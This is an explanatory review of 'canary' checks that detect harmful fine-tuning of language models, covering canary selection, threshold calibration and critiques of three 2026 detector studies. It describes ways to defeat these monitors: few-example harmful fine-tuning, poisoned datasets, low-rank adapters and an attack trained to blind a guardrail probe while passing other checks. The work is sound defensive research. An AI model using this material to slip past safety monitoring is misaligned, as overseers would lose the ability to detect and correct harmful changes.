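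The provider also needs some idea of the auditor's method. When Hoque and colleagues left a method out of the classifier's training data, recognition fell to 54% for images altered until their label flipped and 66% for images chosen by disagreement with altered models. It stayed at 98% or above for the other three methods.

This problem matters when an outside auditor has to rely on the company under audit to run the model, because the company could substitute the answers. A developer who runs canaries on their own copy doesn't face it. The experiments used image classifiers, so the numbers may not carry over to text prompts, but the results are still a reason to prefer ordinary-looking canaries to heavily optimised ones when someone else controls the model.

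### Inputs that react to harmful changes

A Border Input would be a bad canary for fine-tuning because its reading is likely to change after almost any update, including a useful one. A developer needs a reading that tracks behaviour worth keeping. A common choice is the loss on a refusal. The gradient of this loss is called a safety gradient.

Any list of harmful requests will contain many that test nearly the same thing. Selection by gradient looks for a small set of prompts that cover the directions found in a larger one:

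1. Collect several hundred candidate prompts, each with the response the model should give, and compute the gradient of each response's loss.
2. Scale every gradient to length one and stack them as the rows of a matrix G.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of G. This gives perpendicular directions in weight space, v₁, v₂ and so on, each with a singular value σ₁, σ₂ and so on, in decreasing order. The square of σⱼ is the sum of the squared components of all the gradients along vⱼ.
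4. Keep the first r directions, where r is just large enough for their squared singular values to make up a chosen share of the total, such as 95%.
5. Choose r prompts whose gradients approximately span those directions.

The last step is necessary because vⱼ is usually a mixture of many gradients, and no single prompt produces it. A greedy method works well enough. The developer projects each gradient onto the r directions and picks the prompt with the longest projection. They then remove the component along the chosen projection from each of the others, pick the prompt with the longest remainder, and repeat.

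For example, suppose three prompts have gradients (1, 0, 0), (0.99, 0.14, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the developer wants two canaries. After they pick the first prompt, the parts of the other two gradients perpendicular to the first have lengths 0.14 and 1, so they pick the third prompt. The first two prompts would have been nearly identical canaries, and to first order neither would react to a change in the third weight.

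The decomposition takes less compute than it might seem for a model with billions of weights, because the singular values and the selection depend only on the inner products between gradients. For 500 prompts, these form a 500-by-500 table. Scaling stops prompts with long gradients from dominating, but it also amplifies noise in prompts with near-zero gradients, so the developer should discard those prompts before scaling.

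### Evidence that safety gradients are low-rank

The procedure saves a lot of work only if a few directions account for most of the gradients. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a similar-sounding result in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They computed gradients for refusals, maths problems and code on three models with seven or eight billion weights. They arranged each gradient into matrices matching the model's blocks of weights and took the singular value decomposition of each matrix. For refusals, the ten largest singular values accounted for 85% to 90% of the total squared size, compared with 32% to 48% for maths and code.

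Zhang and colleagues also compared the gradient from one refusal with the gradient from a whole batch. In the Llama model, the leading directions of the two gradients overlapped by more than 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then used a single refusal to protect a model during fine-tuning. Whenever the training gradient conflicted with the refusal's current gradient, they projected it away from the refusal's leading directions. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 1.5% to 95.5% without the protection, and to 1.9% with it.

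Zhang and colleagues' results do not show that one canary is enough. They decomposed each gradient internally, block by block, while canary selection requires comparing the gradients of different prompts. These two analyses can lead to opposite conclusions. In a two-by-two block of weights, for example, one prompt's gradient might have its only nonzero entry in the top left corner and another's in the top right. The overlap measure is 1 because both entries are in the top row. But the inner product of the gradients is 0, so an update along the second gradient has no first-order effect on the first prompt's loss.

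The protection can work despite this because it removes far more than one dimension. In a square block with 4,096 rows, ten of the directions that Zhang and colleagues use account for 40,960 dimensions, while a single canary covers one dimension in the entire model. Their result is good evidence for the fine-tuning method, but only indirect evidence about how many canaries a check needs.

The length of the texts may also explain part of the contrast with maths and code. Each token adds a rank-one matrix to the gradient of an ordinary weight matrix, so the gradient from a 30-token text has rank at most 30, whatever the text is about. Refusals are often short and similarly worded, which would help concentrate their gradients in a few directions.

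Harms outside the sampled prompts are a separate problem. Zhang and colleagues tried refusals from particular harm categories, such as malware or fraud. Each usually brought harmful answers close to zero in its own category but did not always protect against harms in the others. General refusals, such as declining to help bypass security checks, worked across all the tested categories, about as well as a mixed batch of 64.

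None of the refusals appeared in the test set, which is a sensible precaution. But every category involved requests that a model should openly decline, so the experiment doesn't show whether a refusal's gradient would reveal that a model had started adding security flaws to code, or had learned to misbehave only after a secret phrase. A singular value decomposition can't solve this problem, because it only recombines directions already present in the sampled gradients.

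### Assembling a working set

The list of candidates therefore matters more than the algebra used to select from it. The decomposition also favors harms that are common in the list. If five of 1,000 candidates concern a rare harm, their scaled gradients make up at most 0.5% of the total squared size, and a 95% cutoff could discard them entirely. To prevent this, a developer can run the selection separately within each harm category or reserve at least one canary for each.

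The systems described so far used between four and 100 inputs. To first order, each additional canary covers at most one more direction, and near-duplicates add very little. Suppose a developer has sixteen canaries with gradients of equal length, and the cosine between every pair is 0.9. One direction then accounts for 91% of the gradients' total squared length. Within the gradients' span, an update perpendicular to that direction changes the readings, taken together, about one-twelfth as much as an equally large update along it. The set nominally covers sixteen directions, but noise could easily hide updates along fifteen of them.

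Near-duplicate canaries are still useful because a refusal score can change by chance on a single prompt, and averaging several similar prompts gives a steadier reading. This is a reason to group similar canaries and count each group as one probe when assessing coverage.

Redundancy also makes canaries harder to keep secret. An attacker who has the model's weights and learns one canary in a group of near-duplicates can estimate the gradients of the rest. Prompts from public benchmarks and the example refusal that Zhang and colleagues printed in their paper are poor choices for the same reason. Hu and colleagues assume that a trusted third party stores the test prompts. This protects the exact texts, but the results of Hoque and colleagues suggest that a dishonest provider may still recognise prompts made by a known method.

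To keep canaries out of the training data, the developer has to remove paraphrases as well as exact copies. If a customer's dataset contains a paraphrase of a canary together with the correct refusal, training on it lowers the canary's loss, and the update can pass even if it weakens refusals of other requests. A text search can miss paraphrases, so the developer can also compare each training example's gradient with the canary gradients and inspect any example whose cosine similarity with a canary gradient is close to 1.

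## How are alarm thresholds calibrated?

Nearly every update moves the canary readings a little, so the developer has to find out how much movement is normal before treating any of it as an alarm. The usual way is to calibrate the check on harmless updates:

1. Choose a score for each update, such as the rise in one canary's loss or the largest rise across all the canaries.
2. Collect harmless updates like the ones the check will face, with the same starting model, training method and range of dataset sizes. Run a full evaluation on each to confirm that it is harmless.
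3. Compute the score of every update.
4. Set the threshold from these scores, and fix it before scoring any new update.

The second step takes the most work because it requires the full evaluations that canaries are meant to replace. Mistakes in this step usually make the check less sensitive. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports this effect for outlier detection in general. When outliers get into the reference data, the test tends to raise fewer false alarms than intended, but it also detects fewer real outliers.

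### Two ways to set the threshold

Suppose that across 99 harmless updates, a canary's loss rises by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004 and a largest rise of 0.021. One common rule sets the threshold two standard deviations above the mean, at 0.010. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of harmless updates will exceed it. But canary scores can be skewed, especially when each one is the largest of several readings. With the same rule, an exponential distribution gives a false-alarm rate of 5%, and some distributions give 20%, even if the developer knows the true mean and standard deviation.

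The rank rule sets the threshold at the largest of the 99 harmless scores, here 0.021. Its false-alarm rate is at most 1%, whatever the shape of the score distribution. If a new harmless update's score and the 99 earlier ones are independent draws from the same distribution, the 100 scores are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. Each score is then equally likely to be the largest, so the new one has a one in 100 chance of exceeding all the others. Ties can only lower that chance.

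More generally, a threshold at the k-th largest of n harmless scores gives a false-alarm rate of at most k/(n + 1). Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express the same rule as a p-value. With larger scores counting as more suspicious, it is

p = (1 + number of harmless scores at least as large as the new one) / (n + 1)

The developer raises an alarm when p is at most the chosen rate α. Bates and colleagues test data points, but their argument assumes only that the scores are exchangeable, so it can also apply to weight updates. With n harmless updates, the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1). If a developer has 20 harmless updates and sets α below 1/21, or about 4.8%, the alarm can never go off.

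The 1% rate is an average over all the sets of 99 updates the developer might have collected. Any particular set gives a threshold that is somewhat too high or too low. When the threshold is the largest of 99 scores, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds x is (1 − x)⁹⁹, which follows from the distribution Bates and colleagues give for that rate. About one developer in seven would therefore have a rate above 2%, and one in twenty a rate above 3%. A developer using the largest score needs 299 harmless updates to be 95% sure that the rate is no more than 1%.

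### Why calibration does not limit misses

The rank argument applies only to harmless updates, so it doesn't guarantee that the rank rule will detect harmful ones. If a developer replaced the canary reading with a random number, the rule would still raise false alarms on 1% of harmless updates, but it would miss 99% of harmful ones.

If a rule blocks an update only when it finds statistically significant harm, weak evidence favours acceptance. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) compared such a rule with a non-inferiority rule in a simulation in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. The non-inferiority rule released an update only if there was significant evidence that no group of test cases had lost more than 0.02 in average score. There were 32 groups of 512 cases, and the simulated update lowered one group's score by 0.022 and raised the others. The first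 rule released the update in 99.7% of trials, and the non-inferiority rule released it in 2.6%.

The update was only 0.002 beyond the tolerance, so the 99.7% figure doesn't mean the first rule would miss a serious failure. But a canary threshold calibrated on harmless updates works like that rule, because it accepts any update that doesn't look unusual. More noise makes this kind of check easier to pass and a non-inferiority test harder to pass.

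Non-inferiority tests need a lot of data. Zhang, Wu and Qian also tried one on small networks that classify handwritten digits, and it rejected every proposed update, including some that raised average accuracy. They had only 35 to 37 test images per class. With so few images, their method has a margin of about 41 percentage points at a 5% error level, while the tolerated drop was 3 points. A developer with sixteen canaries would have the same problem if they treated the canaries as a sample of all harmful requests.

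To estimate the miss rate directly, the developer needs a set of harmful updates. Suppose the developer tests 100 and the check catches them all. If the true miss rate were m, the chance of no misses would be (1 − m)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when m is about 3%. The developer can therefore put a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3% on the miss rate. This bound applies only to harmful updates drawn in the same way as the sample. If all 100 came from fine-tuning on openly dangerous questions, the bound doesn't cover updates that plant a secret trigger phrase. And if the developer made all 100 from a single dataset with different random seeds, they may provide little more evidence than a single test.

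Developers can sometimes limit damage without a harmful sample. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses the fact that a classifier's accuracy can change only on inputs where the old and new versions disagree. If they disagree on 1% of traffic, accuracy can't have fallen by more than one percentage point, whatever caused the change. In the paper's experiments, 56% of harmless updates passed on this basis without any human labels. But the guarantee doesn't cover open-ended generated text, and it limits only the drop in average accuracy, so an update that misbehaves only on a rare phrase could still pass.

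### Choosing between false alarms and misses

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms and increases misses. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives a simple formula for the trade-off, which also applies to weight updates. Let π be the share of proposed updates that are beneficial, G their average gain, and L the average loss from a harmful one. If the check accepts a fraction a of beneficial updates and a fraction b of harmful ones, accepting updates improves the model on average exactly when

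πaG > (1 − π)bL

Suppose 95% of updates are beneficial and the rest are harmful, and the check accepts 99% of the beneficial ones and half of the harmful ones. The average effect is still positive unless a harmful update does more than about 38 times as much damage as a beneficial one does good. That check might be acceptable if harmful updates only make the model slightly less accurate, but probably not if they make it start helping people make weapons.

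Alarms are also hard to interpret when harmful updates are rare. If one update in 1,000 is harmful and the check detects 90% of harmful updates with a 1% false-alarm rate, only about 8% of its alarms are real. Reviewers who investigate mostly false alarms may start to ignore the real ones.

Adding a second group of canaries can reduce misses, but the benefit depends on how often both groups miss the same updates. If each group misses 20% of harmful updates and the misses are independent, together they miss only 4%. If both groups miss exactly the same updates, the combined miss rate is still 20%.

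### Testing many canaries and many updates

Adding canaries makes false alarms more likely. If twenty independent canaries each have a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If the canaries aren't independent, the chance can be lower or slightly higher, but never more than 20%.

One remedy is to give each of the twenty canaries a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, which keeps the total at or below 1% but requires 1,999 harmless updates under the rank rule. The developer can instead combine the readings into one score, such as the largest rise across the canaries, and rank it against the same score for only 99 harmless updates. The developer may want to rescale the readings first so that the noisiest canary doesn't dominate the score. The scaling factors should come from a separate batch of updates, because using the 99 calibration updates to set them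 would treat those updates differently from the new one.

False alarms also accumulate over time. If 100 harmless updates each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 63%. If all 100 are instead compared with the same threshold, set at the largest of 99 earlier scores, the chance is 100/199, or about 50%, because each of the 199 scores is equally likely to be the largest. Both cases average one false alarm, but the alarms are more concentrated with a shared threshold, because a developer whose threshold is too low gets them repeatedly.

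The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that p-values from one calibration set are dependent for this reason. This dependence matters if the developer pools the p-values of many updates to look for a slow trend. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling p-values, can then raise far too many false alarms. When the calibration set is large and there are three times as many new scores as calibration scores, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of about 20%.

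Some methods instead set a total error budget for a whole series of updates. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) assigns part of the budget to each round and keeps the old version unless the evidence for the new one is strong enough. Balachandran spreads one budget over an unlimited series. A simple schedule gives half the budget to the first update, a quarter to the second, and so on. With a total of 5%, the tenth update gets about 0.005%. A rank rule at that level would need more than 20,000 calibration updates, so a long series needs a schedule that shrinks more slowly or a different test.

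### Small losses that add up

Comparing each update only with the previous version lets small increases in a canary's loss accumulate undetected. Suppose the threshold is a rise of 0.01, and each of 100 updates raises the loss by 0.009. Every update passes, but the total rise is 0.9. A second limit of 0.05 on the total rise since the original model would trigger an alarm at the sixth update.

The limit on total change needs its own calibration, because a long series of harmless updates may move the readings a long way. The total is best compared with totals from harmless series of about the same length.

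Medical statisticians call this kind of decline bio-creep. A new drug that is slightly worse than the current one can pass a non-inferiority trial, become the new standard, and then be replaced by one that is slightly worse still. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same problem in diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity (the share of ill patients detected) and specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared), and tolerated a drop of 5 percentage points in either. Each proposed version lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. A policy that compared each version only with the last approved one let both measures fall well below their starting values.

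In a second simulation, comparing proposals only with the original version also did badly, about as badly as approving everything. The proposals improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. By the time the decline began, the software was so much better than the original that bad updates still passed. Feng, Emerson and Simon recommend comparing each proposal with every version approved so far. For a canary, one can approximate this with little computation by limiting how far the loss may rise above the lowest loss of any accepted version.

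Their error guarantees assume a constant patient population. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) describes this as the main weakness of such methods, which control the error rate only if the data are independent and identically distributed over the whole period.

### When the scores are not exchangeable

A model that learns continuously is likely to violate the exchangeability assumption. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this in test-time adaptation for forecasting quantities such as electricity use and traffic. A frozen model predicts the next 96 time steps, and a small adapter learns from the errors to correct later forecasts. A monitor checks the same errors for signs of harm.

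The monitor ranks each new error score among earlier ones, as in the rank rule, to get a p-value. It combines these p-values into a running total that grows when unusually large errors keep arriving, and it raises an alarm when the total reaches 20. In the textbook version of this method, if the scores are exchangeable, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

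Han and colleagues tested the monitor with three forecasting models on five public datasets. It raised at least one alarm in all 135 runs without injected errors. The textbook version did so in all 180 of its runs, whereas exchangeable scores would lead to alarms in at most nine on average. Real data can change on their own, so these alarms don't prove that the monitor was at fault. To test the monitor without that possibility, the researchers ran a simulation in which nothing changed. Each forecast covers 96 time steps and shares 95 of them with the next forecast, so a single odd value affects 96 scores in a row. The textbook monitor raised an alarm in two or three of 60 runs when the simulation drew fresh values for every forecast, and in 58 or 59 when consecutive forecasts shared values.

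A simpler fixed cutoff failed too: it was supposed to act on 0.1% of steps, but in runs without injected errors it acted on a median of 34%. Any threshold that comes from an assumed distribution instead of measured scores carries this risk.

False alarms also did direct damage because the system reset the adapter's uncertainty estimates after each alarm, which made the adapter learn faster from the next errors. With immediate feedback, 60 of 450 runs diverged, including runs with deliberately corrupted data. Removing the reset cut the number of diverging runs to one.

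Canary scores from a continually trained model could depend on one another in a similar way. Consecutive updates often share training data, carry over the optimizer's running averages, and start from weights that the previous update produced. Ninety-nine consecutive updates from one training run may therefore contain much less information than 99 separate runs. Han and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the monitor only every 96th score, but the monitor still raised alarms in 10 or 11 of 45 runs without injected errors. Calibrating on updates from separate runs is safer but takes more computing time.

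The adapter could also hide a real change from the monitor. When Han and colleagues introduced a lasting shift in the data, the adapter corrected for it within 96 steps and its errors returned to normal, while the frozen model's errors stayed at least 14 times their usual level. A detector that used the frozen model's errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, but the same detector raised none when it used the adapter's errors. Canary inputs stay out of training, which should prevent this kind of masking, but the result is another reason to keep the original model for comparison.

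### A threshold between healthy and failing runs

If a developer has examples of both harmless and harmful changes, they can look for a gap between the two sets of scores. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) does this for image classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that cause a wrong label. To save compute, this training can use a one-step attack. Sometimes the classifier loses its resistance to stronger attacks within one epoch (a full pass through the training data) but still resists the one-step attack, so the training loss does not reveal the failure.

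After every epoch, Pan's guard measures accuracy under a ten-step attack on 1,000 held-out images and compares it with the best value so far. If accuracy has fallen by more than the threshold, the guard replaces the current weights with a running average of recent weights, which usually remains resistant for longer. Pan set the threshold at 8 percentage points. Over 600 healthy epochs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first bad epoch of every observed collapse it fell by at least 9.6 points.

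The table gives final accuracy under a stronger set of attacks for each run at each threshold:

| Threshold (points) | Final accuracy of each run (%) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50.42, 49.90, 50.54 |
| 5 | 50.72, 50.43, 50.57, 50.63 |
| 8 | 50.19, 50.40, 50.61, 50.60 |
| 10 | 7.94 |
| 12 | 50.40, 7.84 |

Two runs, one with a threshold of 8 and the other with a threshold of 10, were identical through epoch 18, but the first ended at 50.61% accuracy and the second at 7.94%. The threshold of 8 caught the first bad epoch, while the threshold of 10 triggered a reset one epoch later, when the collapse had already damaged the running average. A threshold of 3 caused ten unnecessary resets across three runs, but these hardly affected the final accuracy. Since missing a bad epoch did far more harm than a false alarm in these runs, a threshold toward the lower end of the gap would have been at least as sensible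 as one in the middle.

The gap is less certain than it would be with 600 independent epochs, because each run lasts 100 epochs, so the healthy data amount to only about six runs, and epochs within a run aren't independent. Pan also notes that seeing no collapses in four guarded runs is consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. In one other run, no threshold on held-out accuracy would have caught the collapse, because accuracy on the held-out images stayed at 59% while accuracy on the test images, under a 50-step attack, fell to 26%.

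## How well have canary checks worked in experiments?

Three studies from 2026 tested checks like these on language models and reported headline detection rates at or near 100% for bad updates. But most of the tests were easy, and none used an update trained to get past the canaries.

### Perplexity on a private set of harmful questions

Antonelli and colleagues designed their detector for a provider that offers test-time training on examples customers upload. The attacker uploads five harmful requests, each paired with the first 10 to 20 tokens of a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here is a tutorial". Across seven models, training on these examples produced at least one harmful answer in ten tries for 95% of test requests. Putting the same examples in the prompt without training did so for only 11%. Most of the attack's success therefore comes from the change in the weights, which is a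 reason to check them.

The detector doesn't look at the customer's data, only at the provider's 100 private questions, which come from a public benchmark called JailbreakBench. For each question, it subtracts the target answer's perplexity after the update from its perplexity before. The score is the mean of these 100 drops divided by their standard deviation:

d = mean(D) / sd(D)

The provider flags the update if d exceeds a threshold set separately for each model. The four thresholds ranged from 0.56 to 0.91. The provider also tracks perplexity on 100 maths questions but doesn't use it to decide whether to flag the update.

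Antonelli and colleagues tested the detector on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. All the updates used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a pair of small matrices beside each of the chosen weight matrices. Harmful updates came from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, and from a set of requests about weapons and illegal drugs. Harmless ones came from a general instruction dataset and a maths dataset. The researchers used half of the updates to set the thresholds and the other half to test them. The detector caught every harmful update in the test half. It raised no false alarms on two models and had a false-alarm rate of at most 2% on the other two.

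The test half contained only 49 harmful and 50 harmless updates per model, so a single update is about 2% of either group. If the updates are treated as independent, catching all 49 harmful ones is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%, and one false alarm among the 50 harmless ones is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

The test was also easy in several ways. The attack trains the model to begin its answer with agreement, and the canary targets are openings of the same kind, so the detector measures almost exactly what the attack changes. JailbreakBench took some of its questions from older benchmarks, including AdvBench, so a few canaries may closely match the attacker's examples. This overlap can't explain the whole result, because the detector also caught the updates from the weapons and drugs requests, which have a separate origin. None of the harmless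 updates came from a dataset about crime, medicine or computer security, where I expect false alarms to be most common.

A less obvious weakness is that d stays low when only a few canaries show a large drop, because dividing by the standard deviation favors drops that are consistent across the canaries. If one target becomes far more likely and the other 99 don't change, d is 0.1, however large the drop. With ten targets affected, d is at most 0.33, still below all four thresholds. At least 25 of the 100 canaries have to show a drop to trigger the most sensitive detector, and at least 46 to trigger the least sensitive one, so an update that unlocked only one kind of harm could pass.

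When Antonelli and colleagues trained a model on five examples from a single category, such as cybercrime or harassment, the damage nearly always spread to other categories. For almost every pairing of training and test categories, the model gave at least one harmful answer to more than 85% of requests. The detector is well suited to catching such broad damage.

The detector results cover only this few-example attack. Training only on the user's own request also weakened safety, raising the average share of requests with at least one harmful answer from 4% to 17%. The study has no detection rate for this case, which is closer to the accidental damage a provider would see without an attacker.

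Whether the detector is lightweight, as Antonelli and colleagues call it, depends on what it is compared with. An update of five steps on five examples takes about as much arithmetic as 75 forward passes on single examples. Reading all 200 canaries on the new weights takes 200 forward passes, even if the provider has stored the old readings. If the texts are of similar length, the check takes more than twice as much computation as the update.

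They also acknowledge that an attacker could probably evade the detector by learning or guessing the private questions, or by adding a training penalty that limits the shift on a public substitute for those questions. They leave both attacks to future work.

### Hidden states on unlabelled prompts

Parekh tried to detect contamination (harmful examples mixed into a benign fine-tuning dataset) without using harmful test questions. The auditor has the original model, the fine-tuned model and 10 to 30 ordinary prompts from the same subject area, without labels or target answers.

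For each prompt, the detector takes the hidden state (the vector of activations) at the last token of a middle layer in both models and subtracts one from the other. It passes the difference through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It then removes features that seem to reflect style and formatting, and squares the length of the remainder. The model's score is the average of these values over all prompts. The detector raises an alarm when the score is more than two standard deviations above the mean for clean fine-tuning.

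Parekh reports most results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen contaminated case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can't show whether a threshold chosen in advance will work.

The main experiments fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on medical advice of which 1% to 20% was harmful. AUROC was 1.000 at every level. At 1%, the confidence interval was 0.997 to 1.000, and the two-standard-deviation threshold caught all the contamination. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.5, which is good evidence that the score doesn't react to just any change in the data.

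The abstract extends the 1% result to four model architectures, but the detailed results at 1% are only for the Qwen model. In the comparison across models, three of the four reached an AUROC of at least 0.95, mostly at 5% contamination. SmolLM2-1.7B reached only about 0.82 because its scores varied much more after clean fine-tuning. At an AUROC of 0.82, if the clean and contaminated scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold two standard deviations above the clean mean would catch only about a quarter of contaminated cases.

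The main result is also odd because twenty times as much harmful data barely widened the gap between contaminated and clean scores, from 3.3 standard deviations at 1% contamination to 3.7 at 20%. In the formula for the smallest detectable contamination, Parekh assumes that the gap grows in proportion to the share of harmful data. With the values given for the Qwen model, a shift of 25 per unit of contamination and a standard deviation of 0.59, the formula implies an AUROC of about 0.62 at 1%, not the reported 1.000. Perhaps the effect levels off below 1%, or the clean and contaminated runs differed in some other way. Results at lower contamination levels, from many independent fine-tuning runs, would help to settle this.

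The claim that hidden states reveal contamination long before outputs do also rests on a fairly weak comparison. The output test counted harmful answers to 30 prompts, with the difference between the two models amplified, and found nothing below 7.5% contamination. It didn't compare the probabilities of fixed target answers, which is what a perplexity canary does. On the separate task of telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, comparing the two models' output probabilities worked as well as the hidden-state method, with an AUROC of 0.96 for both.

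### Were the "adaptive" attacks adaptive?

Parekh describes three tests as adaptive attacks, all on the Qwen model with 2% to 15% contamination:

| Change to the attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Harmful answers rewritten in clinical language | 1.000 |
| Random noise added to the parameter updates | 0.953 to 0.980 |
| Training restricted to a rank-4 LoRA adapter | 0.815 to 0.862 |

None of these tests optimises an attack against the detector. An adaptive attacker would normally include the detector's score in the training objective, or at least use knowledge of its prompts, layer or autoencoder. The tests show how well the detector works against three variations on a blind attack, which is useful but much weaker evidence than a test against an adaptive attacker. The noise result also falls short of the "full robustness" claimed in the abstract.

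The adapter result is the most worrying of the three because the attacker needs no skill. LoRA is a standard way to fine-tune a model with limited compute, and all the updates in Antonelli and colleagues' detector experiment used it. Parekh argues that a rank-4 adapter is self-defeating for the attacker, since the restriction that hides the update also limits how much harm it can implant. That is possible, but the paper doesn't report how harmful the rank-4 models were. Antonelli and colleagues' attacks succeeded with LoRA on every model they tried, so low-rank updates can do serious damage in some settings.

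### Stored prompts and a frozen guardrail

Shire and Kim instead asked whether an update to a language model breaks a guardrail that depends on it. Their guardrail is an activation probe that flags harmful prompts, with a threshold chosen to flag 1% of benign ones. The developer then updates the model but leaves the probe and threshold unchanged. Shire and Kim count the guardrail as damaged if the share of benign prompts it flags at least doubles or falls to half or less. The model itself may be no more harmful than before, even when the guardrail is damaged.

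Their main check needs only stored benign prompts. The developer runs them through the old and new models and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the probe's scores. If the scores are roughly normal, the share above the threshold T is Q((T − μ)/σ), where Q is the upper tail of the normal distribution. The check compares the new share with the old one:

G = Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

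The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Suppose the threshold starts 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, where it flags 1% of benign prompts. If an update raises every score by half a standard deviation, the estimated share flagged rises to 3.4%, and the alarm goes off.

Shire and Kim tested this estimated-rate check on seven updates between public models, two of them with a second dataset. They put probes at many layers, which gave 156 cases. On one fixed split of the data, the check flagged 97 of 110 damaged cases and 4 of 46 undamaged ones. Averaged over 1,000 random splits, it flagged 92% of the damaged cases and 10% of the undamaged ones.

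These 156 cases are much less informative than 156 separate updates would be, because many are different layers of the same model. Performance also varied between updates. The check caught about one in three damaged layers for Qwen2.5-7B. For the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, it flagged two of the three undamaged layers. Simply counting how many stored prompts crossed the threshold worked about as well overall, flagging 94% of damaged cases and 11% of undamaged ones.

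Two alternative checks failed. The first flagged an update if the probe's AUROC dropped sharply or was low afterward, and it caught only 2% of the damaged cases. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks prompts, so it doesn't change when an update raises every score by the same amount, even if that pushes many benign prompts over the threshold. When a study reports only AUROC, readers therefore have good reason to ask for detection and false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold. The second check, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any difference between the old and new score distributions, flagged 97% of damaged cases but also 46% of undamaged ones. Canary inputs that react to every change in the weights have the same problem.

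### A targeted attack and a labelled canary

Shire and Kim then tested an attacker who knows the guardrail, controls the update and wants the guardrail to miss harmful prompts in one category. The attacker trains a small adapter that lowers the probe's scores on prompts in that category, while keeping the probe's scores on other prompts and the model's general behaviour close to those of a clean update.

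Researchers trained 30 attacked versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, one for each combination of three categories, two attack strengths and five random seeds. An attack counted as successful if it lowered detection in its category by at least 10 percentage points, both at the frozen threshold and at one recalculated after the update. The model also had to pass the AUROC check, the estimated-rate check and two tests of similarity to a clean update. In one category, three of the five stronger attacks succeeded.

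Seven attacks failed only because the model's score on a general science test fell outside the clean range by one to four questions out of 2,376. If one of those had passed, a second category would also have had three successes. The estimated-rate check flagged seven of the 30 attacked models. It had worked well on ordinary updates, but it uses only benign prompts, and this attack was designed not to affect the model's behavior on them.

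After scoring the attack, Shire and Kim added a canary check that uses harmful prompts. For each of the three categories, the developer holds 47 to 99 labelled prompts that neither the attack nor the evaluation uses. The check measures the largest fall in detection rate across the three categories. It flagged all eight of the stronger attacks that had reduced detection by at least 10 points at both thresholds, including the three that had passed every other check. In total, it flagged 12 of the 30 attacked models.

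Taking the largest fall instead of an average avoids the weakness in Antonelli and colleagues' score, because damage to just one category can trigger the alarm. But the developer needs labelled prompts for every category that matters. In this experiment, the canary covered exactly the three categories that the attack targeted. Shire and Kim state that the canary protects only the categories it covers, and only while its prompts stay secret.

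The canary caught all eight attacks, but that result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 31%, even if the attacks count as independent. The evidence on false alarms is even weaker. The canary raised no alarms in 603 clean readings, but Shire and Kim chose its threshold to produce that result. The readings also appear to come from only three clean models, each scored on 201 splits of the data. Under the rank rule for calibration, three harmless updates can only guarantee that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 25%, which is far above one in 603.

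It also matters that Shire and Kim designed the canary after they knew what the attack had done, and that no attacker has had a chance to respond to it. They looked at preliminary canary scores before the registered run, and afterwards chose the set of eight attacks as their main result over a slightly looser set of nine. They disclose this, and the choice didn't affect the detection rate, because the canary caught every attack in both sets. The canary was less good at measuring the size of the loss, coming within a factor of 1.5 of the true fall in only five of the nine cases.

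### How the attackers compare

The table compares the three checks that aim to catch an attacker.

| | Perplexity detector | Hidden-state detector | Labelled guardrail canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Four, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights | Four, with 0.5 to 2 billion weights | One, with 7 billion weights |
| Canary inputs | 100 harmful questions with target answers | 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts | 47 to 99 harmful prompts in each of three categories |
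| Reading | Consistency of the fall in perplexity | Size of the change in hidden states | Largest fall in a category's detection rate |
| Best detection result | 49 of 49 on each model | AUROC of 1.000 at 1% contamination | 8 of 8 |
| False alarms | At most 1 in 50 on each model | Below 2.5% if scores are normal | None, because of how the threshold was chosen |
| Attacker's knowledge of the canaries | None | None | None |

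The attackers differ in what they control. Antonelli and colleagues' attacker supplies five training examples, and Parekh's supplies part of a larger dataset. Shire and Kim's attacker is by far the strongest of the three, because it controls the weights directly and knows the guardrail in detail. But even this attacker knows nothing about the canary, which didn't exist when the attack was trained.

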